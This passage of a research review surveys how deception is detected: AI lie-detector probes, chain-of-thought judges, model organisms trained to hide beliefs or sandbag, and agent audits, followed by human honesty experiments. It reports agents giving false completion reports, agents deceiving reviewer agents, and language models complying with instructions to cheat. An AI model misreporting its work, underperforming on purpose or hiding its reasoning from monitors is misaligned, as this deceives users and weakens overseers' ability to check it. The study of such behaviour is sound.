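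Stronger critics identified the company more often. Qwen 72B identified it in 75% of first drafts and 48% of final ones when judging drafts by a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. The smaller model managed 61% and 36% when judging its own drafts. In a smaller test, removing the company descriptions and leaving only the names lowered the identification rate from 62% to 50%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones might be better at writing drafts or judging them.

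The critic's task was easier than a real legislator's in one respect, because every amendment had a hidden beneficiary and the critic's list of options always included it. The experiment couldn't measure how often a critic would wrongly accuse someone who wrote an honest amendment, which may happen to help some companies more than others.

### Reviewers that accept false claims

In many proposed uses of AI agents, one agent checks another's work. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three such arrangements, in which an applicant agent asked a reviewer agent to approve a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report. Each request had a flaw that gave the reviewer grounds to refuse, and the reviewer could consult the relevant documents.

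Telling the applicant to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, or 36 points when counting only deceptive applicants that made a false claim and later admitted it. Part of both increases may come from persistence, because applicants told to deceive could continue after a refusal, while ordinary applicants had to accept the reviewer's first decision.

Some applicants told to deceive made a claim that the documents contradicted and others did not, so Smith and colleagues could compare the two groups' approval rates.

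| Type of review | Approved, with a false claim | Approved, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 48% | 16% |
| Computer code | 48% | 44% |
| All three types | 43% | 27% |

The applicants chose whether to make a false claim, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap. The small gap for code doesn't mean that those reviewers resisted deception, because most approvals without a false claim relied partly on statements the applicant couldn't have known to be true. The documents neither confirmed nor contradicted these statements, but the reviewers repeated them as facts.

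Reviewers were much better at recognising open pressure. When they refused an applicant that had threatened them, they named the pressure 80% of the time and usually said that it had not affected their decision. A reviewer that resists threats in a test may therefore still believe a false statement.

Applicants told to be persuasive but not to invent anything made false claims in 57% of conversations, compared with 3.5% for ordinary applicants. When asked afterwards whether they had said anything they believed was false, some models admitted nearly all their false claims, while one admitted only 18% of them.

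### Do results from games carry over?

The AVCORP investigator is told that exactly two of the four other players are Evil. Over all rounds of the 25 test games, about 77% of the best trained detector's accusations were right. It named about 80% of the Evil players and wrongly accused about 24% of the Good ones. If only 5% of agents were deceptive and its error rates stayed the same, about 15% of its accusations would be right. It might accuse fewer agents if told that deceivers were rare, but nobody has trained it to do so.

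The rules also make evidence in Avalon unusually conclusive. If the investigator and one partner go on a quest and it fails, the partner must be Evil, because Good players never sabotage. Real agents also fail by accident. If honest partners spoiled one quest in ten, the probability that the partner was Evil after a failure would be 91%. It would drop to 34% if only 5% of partners were Evil to begin with.

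Generated dialogue may make detection easier too. In AVCORP, 10 of the 37 tactics were available only to Good players and 18 only to Evil ones. These 28 tactics account for about 86% of the labelled utterances, so a detector could usually identify the speaker's role from the tactic. The best detector had learned to identify tactics as well as suspects. Outside such a game, honest people also deflect blame, and deceivers share accurate evidence when it suits them. The weaker results on human games are consistent with this explanation, although those games also had different rules.

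Players in a single game have no earlier dealings to draw on, whereas agents that work together repeatedly can acquire reputations. Game players also expect to be lied to, while a reviewer at work may have no reason for suspicion. The Diplomacy detector's approach seems more likely to work outside games than a list of suspicious tactics, since a buyer's agent could also ask what a seller would gain by breaking a promise. But Cicero's estimates come from a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and a purchase or a research project rarely has such a reliable measure of what each side could gain.

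## How can one tell whether an AI model is lying to its user?

Unlike a police interviewer, someone investigating a language model can rewind the conversation and ask something else, record the model's internal activity as it answers, and often read the reasoning it wrote first. If the model worked as an agent, they can also check its report against a log of what it did. Researchers have built lie detectors that use each of these kinds of evidence. The detectors mostly do well when researchers have told the model to lie, but do much worse on many other lies.

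### Asking unrelated questions

The simplest of these detectors needs only a model's yes-or-no answers. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) guessed that a model that had just lied would answer later questions differently, even ones unrelated to the lie. Their method has three steps.

1. After a suspicious statement, the investigator asks 48 fixed questions. Of these, 24 concern lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 have no clear answer, including one in an invented language.
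2. The investigator rewinds the conversation after each question, so that no answer affects the next.
3. A logistic regression converts the 48 answers into a probability that the statement was a lie.

Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the regression to answers from GPT-3.5, which they had told either to lie or to be honest. It separated lies from truths almost perfectly on new topics, with an AUROC above 0.99, and also worked on several other models. The AUROC fell to 0.76 in 52 role-played scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but didn't tell it to, such as selling a dog of an unhealthy breed. When models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Using log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no", raised this to 0.74.

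Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless because GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying. The nonsensical questions worked surprisingly well with log-probabilities, and Pacchiardi and colleagues could not explain why. Their detector may be measuring a readiness to lie more than the lie itself. Its score had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with the model's chance of lying in its next answers. It could flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet lied, and miss one that had lied but was then told to be truthful. The detector might therefore miss a model that lies once and is otherwise honest, although it did well (0.98) on models told to lie about only one topic.

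### Reading activations

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. At each of its layers, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A linear probe usually applies the same logistic formula as the text classifiers described earlier, but to activations instead of features of the text. For a token with activations *h*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the probability that the model is being deceptive is

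*P*(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the best-known probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train it.

1. Take a set of simple factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Present each statement twice as the model's own words, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
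3. Record the activations at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Fit *w* and *b* to distinguish the honest condition from the deceptive one.

To judge a new answer, the investigator averages the probe's scores over the answer's tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold by running the probe on ordinary answers, which they assume are honest, and choosing the score that only 1% of those answers exceed.

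This last step matters a great deal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues, at Britain's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all the token scores from ordinary answers, when it should have averaged the scores within each answer first. With the threshold set correctly, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on the role-playing dataset. Since the probe was the same, the original threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUROC, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports as 0.96 to 0.999.

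Cooney and colleagues also developed a probe that uses a follow-up question. After a suspicious answer, the investigator asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the model's activations where it replies "yes" or "no". In the training examples, some models confess after lying and others deny it, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting whether the reply was "yes" or "no". Asking about honesty or truthfulness instead of lying worked slightly less well.

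### Judging the reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can read it. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the conversation, including the reasoning. They removed the system prompt, the operator's opening instructions, because it might contain an order to lie. GPT-5.5 Pro rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the other model was lying, and the researchers counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie.

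Having a judge read a model's chain of thought to detect lies depends on the model putting its deception into words. Smith and colleagues note that current models struggle to carry out complicated deception without written reasoning, which makes the chain of thought useful evidence for now. But the chain of thought is not always an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Later models might also plan a lie without writing anything down, or write in a code that the judge can't read.

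### Thirty-one models told to lie

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues compared these four detectors on 31 openly available models, the largest with about a trillion parameters. They asked trivia questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answer. They then used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct orders. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

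Median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 for the two probes and the unrelated questions, and about 0.95 for the judge. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a general index of capability. This was encouraging, because earlier evidence had suggested that probes might fail on stronger models. The judge's accuracy was close to chance (0.52 to 0.60) on four older models that do not write separate reasoning.

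A model that lies because it was instructed to may differ from one that lies for other reasons. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares the two cases for one detector. The detector's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 when a prompt told the model to deceive, and between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived without such a prompt.

### What does the model believe?

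Testing a detector on unprompted lies is hard because a model's false statement may be role-play or reflect a changed belief. Smith and colleagues found further signs that Gemini 2.5 Pro treats tests like the one with the President and his documents as fiction. When they asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Once they told it that it could stop role-playing, it almost always gave its real identity.

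In one test, a user told Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, that the correct answer to a biology question would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it had done so deliberately. It chose a false answer, but it probably wasn't trying to deceive the user, because it disclosed what it had done.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem, one of which is to look for statements the model knows are false, whatever its intention. Such statements are easier to produce in large numbers, but identifying them still requires knowing what the model believes, and a detector trained on them would miss true statements that mislead.

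A second proposal is to test deception detectors using the model's chain of thought as ground truth. If a model writes that it will mislead the user, there is little doubt that it intends to. But any deception the model doesn't write about is labelled honest, so the test can't show whether a detector recognises deception or only text about deception.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead define a lie by the model's "default belief", which is what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat. They chose it partly for safety reasons, since a user may be misinformed whether or not the model is playing a part. It gives clear labels, but it also counts an actor's lines as lies.

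The fourth approach is to train a model to hold a hidden belief and then look for signs of that belief in its behaviour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour, and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to be hiding. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers after a certain phrase may have learned only an automatic response to that phrase. Many of the model organisms were also versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable. When asked about four hidden traits it did not have, the ordinary Llama model said it had them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

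### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some were trained to assume that the user was a woman, and some that the user was a man. Others were trained to do badly on purpose at mathematics questions in English, make up citations about AI safety or promote themselves over rival models. All were trained to deny these assumptions or behaviors when asked.

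To make a model with a hidden behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and had the original model answer about 2,000 questions with that prompt, showing its reasoning. A second model made small corrections. The researchers then removed the prompt and trained the original model on the corrected answers, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

The researchers kept only test answers in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, and checked whether the belief also affected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, one model wrote "je suis allée", the form a woman would use. When asked directly, it said it knew nothing about the user's gender. On indirect tests like the translation, models with a hidden belief about the user's gender behaved as intended 60% of the time in the older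 Qwen version and 78% in the newer one. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | about 0.95 | 0.82 | not compared |

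The two probes did better on AUROC than on balanced accuracy, so part of their problem was the threshold. They still tended to score lies higher than truths, but a threshold chosen on ordinary answers separated the two poorly on questions about hidden behaviour.

The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the system prompt of a Qwen model that hadn't been trained to lie, then tested the detectors again. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions remained at chance, so they apparently can't detect this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the model to lie had weakened that probe.

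The judge's score of 0.82 partly reflects how the researchers verified beliefs. They discarded answers whose reasoning didn't reveal the hidden belief, so the judge could always find evidence of it in the reasoning. The test therefore excluded any model whose reasoning never revealed its belief.

Later probes have done better. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs only on statements that contradicted a fact given earlier in the conversation. In October 2026 they reported AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight model organisms that denied a hidden goal, but only 0.63 on one that underperformed at mathematics. The comparable AUROC in the table is 0.75.

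### Different kinds of lie

A detector may also fail because it has learned to recognize only one kind of lie. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests for this with 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four openly available models. Its seven datasets include lies the models were instructed to tell, denials of insider trading, and wrong answers to users who say they plan to do harm. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) explains that the benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about.

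*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions performed near chance on most of the datasets at the usual 1% threshold. A judge model did best overall, but it could not detect lies in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question. In Llama's responses, the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." was a lie 78 times and true 112 times, so the wording does not distinguish the lies from the honest answers. One probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

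Al Zami and colleagues tried to measure the missing fact, which is whether the model knows the answer. They took questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, put the same denial after each, and subtracted the average activations:

knowledge direction = mean(*h*, answerable) − mean(*h*, unanswerable)

One way to test whether a model is lying when it denies something is to measure how far its activation points in a particular direction. An activation that points further in that direction should mean that the denial is false. This method separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models tested, narrowly did so on a third and failed on the fourth. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, all six detectors compared caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

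Training a probe on more examples of one kind of lie doesn't make it reliable at detecting other kinds. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on instructed lies from Liars' Bench. With the most data and full access to the model, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies but 0.67 on other kinds. Adding training examples beyond about 560 generally made detection of other kinds slightly worse, probably because the probes were learning features of the instructions. Access to activations did help detect instructed lies. On average, training on 100 examples with activations from one layer gave better results than training on 3,000 without any.

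Some of the apparent failures on Liars' Bench may be labelling errors. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck Llama's answers to questions from users with harmful plans. The recheck contradicted the supposedly correct answer in 34% of cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one probe to catch every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

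| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose each specialised probe after seeing how it did on that dataset, and some probably did well by chance. Experiments with artificial data suggest that an operator could achieve much of the gain if they knew in advance which deception to look for. A bank worried about concealed trades might know this, but someone auditing a general assistant would not. Running many probes at once also adds false alarms. If 16 independent probes each flagged 1% of honest answers, together they would flag about 15%.

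### Probes and role-play

A probe that scores well may still be detecting something that merely accompanies lies in its training data. In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues published a test of this using 8,916 responses from three models. The models answered factual questions either as ordinary assistants or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania.

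Most of the eight existing probes the researchers tested separated the assistants' true answers from the characters' false ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the probes could have done this by detecting the prompt, since only the characters gave false answers. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, so that a flat-earther, for example, said once that the Earth was flat and once that it was round.

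In a further test, telling the truth conflicted with following instructions. The prompt asked a question such as "What is 7+6?" and required an answer in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", broke this rule, while the false reply, "[11]", followed it. A probe that reacts to disobedience would therefore rate the true reply as more deceptive than the false one. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

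| How researchers trained the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Role-played deception | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
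| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The new probe's training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so obeying no longer always meant telling the truth. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising for that reason, but its success with the characters is better evidence that the training helped. There are probably other misleading associations to find. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

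*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that when a probe for the true answer scores far below 0.5 AUROC on a deceptive model, the cause may be the probe's training rather than the model learning to hide what it knows. If the training examples contain only honest answers, the true answer is always the answer the model gives, and the probe may learn to detect the model's answer instead of the true one. Such probes scored near zero on deceptive models, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive answers reached an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that the truth was still in the activations.

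### Checking the record

If an agent says it sent an email, an investigator can check the outbox. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues audited nine models this way on 477 versions of everyday tasks, each with some pressure to misreport.

1. The auditor, a language model, receives the user's request and a record of everything the agent wrote, did and saw, in order. It also receives a run of the same task without pressure, for context only.
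2. It lists the agent's claims and the evidence bearing on each one.
3. It decides whether any claim or omission misled the user, given what the agent could have known by then, and whether the agent later corrected it.
4. It repeats the audit twice more, and disagreements go to review.

| Model | Runs with a clear verdict, out of 477 | Share of those judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 24.8% |
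| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 15.0% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0% |

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX invented reference numbers for returns that had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist but stopped removing others after a notice threatened its future use. It then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions.

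In most models, pressure from a supposed authority accounted for more deceptive runs than any other factor. Its timing may matter too. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had been deceptive when a notice from a supposed authority arrived at the start. When the notice arrived two turns later, the model was deceptive in 12 of the 23 runs with a clear verdict. Some of this drop would have happened even without the delay, because they had picked tasks on which the model had already been deceptive once.

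One weakness of the ranking is that the auditor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models under test. Another is that GPT-6 Astra's low deception rate leaves out 72 runs without a clear verdict. If all of those were deceptive, its rate would be about 17%. About 83% of the deceptive runs that the auditor could classify involved an explicit false claim, but such claims are the easiest to prove from a record, so omissions may be more common than the audit suggests.

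An audit like this can't warn the user before the false report. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tried to predict misleading reports from the activations of Qwen3-14B as it worked on tasks with broken tools or missing files. Their predictions had an AUROC of about 0.90, even without the last seven steps before the deception showed in the model's behaviour. The AUROC was close to chance after the first step and reached 0.80 after ten. The experiment covered only one fairly small model, and half of the test runs were deceptive.

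Nor can a record of actions settle whether a model that denies having a hidden goal is telling the truth.

### A weak hope and a strong one

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many, perhaps by pointing auditors to answers worth investigating. For this, it only needs to detect something that often accompanies misbehaviour, even if that isn't lying itself. The strong hope is that a detector will justify confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model lacks a specific hidden goal.

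A hypothetical audit shows how far apart the two are. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, which it would lie about. They ask, the model denies it, and the "Did you lie?" probe does not flag the denial. With prior probability *b*, share of lies caught *s* and false positive rate *f*, the remaining chance that the model has the goal is

*b*(1 − *s*) / (*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

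If the probe flags 1% of honest denials, its balanced accuracy of 0.65 means it catches 31% of lies. If it doesn't flag the model's denial, the chance of a hidden goal falls only from 20% to about 15%. The probe would have to catch about 79% of lies to lower that chance to 5%. If it flags the denial, the chance rises to about 89%, which is a good reason to investigate further. These figures assume that the false positive rate stays at 1% on questions about hidden goals, and the trouble with thresholds suggests it may not.

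The evidence so far supports the weak hope, and Cooney and colleagues consider the strong one far out of reach. Better probes may narrow the gap, but tests can't fully confirm this because they include only lies that researchers already have some way to recognise. Also, none of the models in their study had learned to evade the detectors, as a model might if its developers used a detector's results to train it.

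## What stops people from deceiving, or from being deceived?

Researchers have also tried to make people lie less and to make targets harder to fool. To test whether a measure makes people more honest, they need to know how much people lie when nobody can catch them.

### Measuring lies without finding liars

In the private die roll, participants roll a die that only they can see and report the result for money. Suppose 600 people take part and everyone who reports a six gets a bonus. About 100 should roll a six, but 180 report one. About 80 of the 500 who rolled something else must have lied:

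(180 − 100) / (600 − 100) = 16%

If everyone were honest, 95% of such experiments would produce between about 82 and 118 sixes, so luck can't explain 180. But nobody can tell which of the 180 lied. The calculation assumes that nobody who rolled a six hid it. *General Belief in a Just World Is Positively Associated with Dishonest Behavior* used the same formula for a coin toss. Participants reported the winning side 63.3% of the time, which suggests that 26.6% of those who lost claimed to have won.

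*Preferences for truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) concluded that people tell the truth in tasks where they could gain by lying mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest. It combined data from 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this changed little even when the stakes were 500 times higher.

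The task needs large groups. If a measure halved the share of liars in the example, a second group of 600 would report about 140 sixes, clearly fewer than the first group's 180. With 60 people in each group, the expected counts would be about 14 and 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, pooled 565 experiments that measured dishonesty with four common tasks. It found substantial publication bias in almost all the measures, so a large preregistered study deserves more weight than several small studies with positive results.

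### Promising to be honest

An honesty oath asks people to promise to tell the truth before they have a chance to lie. Earlier results were mixed, partly because each team used its own wording and task. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 21 oaths in a single experiment with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States (*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*). Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers. They then reported their income, which the researchers already knew, and paid 35% of the reported amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross.

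| Oath | Average share of income declared | People who under-reported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| Promise to be honest about income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| Plain promise "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% | 21.2% |

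Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased the share of income people declared, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath. The estimate for the best oath falls from 8.5 to 7.4 points after correcting for luck, which tends to inflate the top result. Oaths that spelled out what honesty required tended to do well, while those that appealed to trust, empathy or good character had little effect.

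The effect of the oaths' wording is less certain. No oath was significantly better than the plain promise after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, and the plain promise was not significantly better than no oath. The researchers who had proposed and chosen the oaths could not predict which would work best; their forecasts correlated with the results at only 0.07. The control group also read nothing about honesty, so a notice that misreporting was forbidden might have worked as well as a promise.

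People declared slightly more when they took the oath just before reporting their income (87.4%) than when they took it before the sorting task (85.0%). An oath that employees swear when they join a company may therefore do little to keep their expense claims honest years later.

Other experiments also point to a small benefit. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven preregistered studies in which oaths reduced dishonesty by 0.13 standard deviations on average, although in one of them the oath increased it. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a smaller experiment in which 56% of future managers' messages were dishonest without an oath and 41% with one, a difference of borderline significance (*p* = 0.070). The oath did more to reduce lies that hurt the receiver than lies that benefited both sides.

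### Two findings that did not hold up

The case for moral reminders rested largely on an experiment that Mazar, Amir and Ariely published in 2008. Students wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read at school. They then searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10, such as 3.81 and 6.19, and reported how many grids they had solved. Some kept their worksheets, so they could exaggerate without being caught. Among these, students who had recalled books claimed an average of 4.22 grids and those who had recalled commandments claimed 2.77, about as many as students solved when they had to hand in their work.

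Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment with the original authors' advice. The main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 laboratories. Those who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more grids than those who had recalled books. The difference was not significant, and it hardly varied between laboratories or with how religious the students were.

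Students cheated less in the replication than in the original study, so a reminder had less cheating to prevent. Among students who recalled books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, compared with 1.16 more in the original. The replication is therefore weak evidence about whether reminders work where cheating is common. But there is now no good evidence that recalling the commandments helps.

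In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported the second finding, that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The paper included two laboratory experiments and data on 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more, which looked like honesty because drivers have a reason to understate their mileage.

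*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies, with 5,794 participants in total, that found no benefit from signing first. The team included all five original authors. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers in the original experiment had average odometer readings that differed by about 15,000 miles before it began.

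They made the insurance data public, and other researchers found a worse problem. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks published behavioural research, set out strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data:

- Customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles since their last report as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000.
- The new readings, which customers supposedly wrote by hand, contained no more round numbers than chance would produce.
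- Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font, and they seemed to be copies of the other half with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added.

The data could not show who had done this. The journal has since retracted the paper, as Data Colada's *Clusterfake* notes.

These findings don't settle whether signing makes people more honest than not signing. In *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top exaggerated their results, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. That study was very small, and Kristal and colleagues found no such difference in the one experiment where they checked.

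The table compares early estimates with larger tests, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean less dishonesty.

| Measure | Early estimate | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty oath | 0.27 (average of 124 effects) | 0.09 (all 21 oaths together) |
| Recalling the Ten Commandments | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| Signing at the top instead of the bottom | 1.05 (first laboratory experiment) | about 0 |

Only oaths still have an effect in large experiments, and it is a small one.

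### Punishment and the fear of being caught

Someone who cared only about money would lie whenever the expected gain exceeded the expected penalty. If a lie brings in *G* when it succeeds and costs *F* when it fails, and the chance of being caught is *p*, that person lies if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pF*

With £100 to gain and a £300 fine, lying stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 25%. Doubling the fine lowers this to about 14%. In theory, a larger penalty can therefore make up for fewer checks.

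The likelihood of being caught seems to deter people more than the size of the penalty. Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in a 2013 review of research on crime, and one reason may be that offenders rarely think about a punishment they don't expect to receive. Some of the best evidence on lying comes from a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, which Kleven and colleagues published in 2011. Letters threatening an audit made people declare more of the income that only they could report. Employers and banks reported other income directly to the tax office, which left people little opportunity to lie about it. People hid almost none of that income, so the letters made no difference to how much of it they declared.

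The formula also doesn't account for how people cheat. In *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty*, about 55% of 282 participants claimed to have solved puzzles they had not solved. Roughly three-quarters of those participants falsely claimed only one, two or three puzzles, and nobody claimed all ten. They may have wanted to keep thinking of themselves as honest, or just to be believed. Institutions can also change what people or agents gain by lying, for example through reputations or payment rules.

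A lie detector that doesn't work can also deter people from lying. In the "bogus pipeline", which Jones and Sigall introduced in 1971, researchers connect participants to an impressive machine and convince them that it can read their true attitudes. Roese and Jamieson reviewed 31 studies in 1993 and found that people connected to the machine gave less flattering answers about themselves, for example by admitting to prejudice. Researchers usually take these answers to be more honest, but they seldom know independently what the participants really think.

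The National Research Council's argument that polygraph screening might deter spies also depends on people believing that the machine works. The effect should disappear once people learn that the machine is a fake, and the method requires researchers or employers to make people honest by deceiving them. A lie detector can also make the people who use it more willing to accuse others.

### Delegating the lie to a machine

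*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when software reports for them. Participants earned one cent per point reported over ten die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a program in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls, and how | Participants who chose honesty |
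|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program, using a number the participant set for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on one of three sets of examples the participant could choose | about 50% |
| A program with a dial the participant set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating feel less dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program, instead of explicitly telling it to lie by reporting every die roll of one as a six.

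The number of available choices may explain part of the pattern. The dial had seven settings, so if only the full-accuracy setting counted as honest, people who chose at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead. They also held in a second experiment, where participants could choose whether to delegate, although those who did may have been less honest to begin with.

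When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In a die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from a language model than from a human assistant, and in a tax game they asked for only slightly more. But the language models were more likely to comply. When told to cheat fully, humans did so about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) did so about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax game. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may respond differently.

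Köbis and colleagues tried adding a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting in this task was dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. They put the message either in the operator's opening instructions or at the end of the participant's request. A ban at the end of the request worked best: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". This is awkward in practice because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it.

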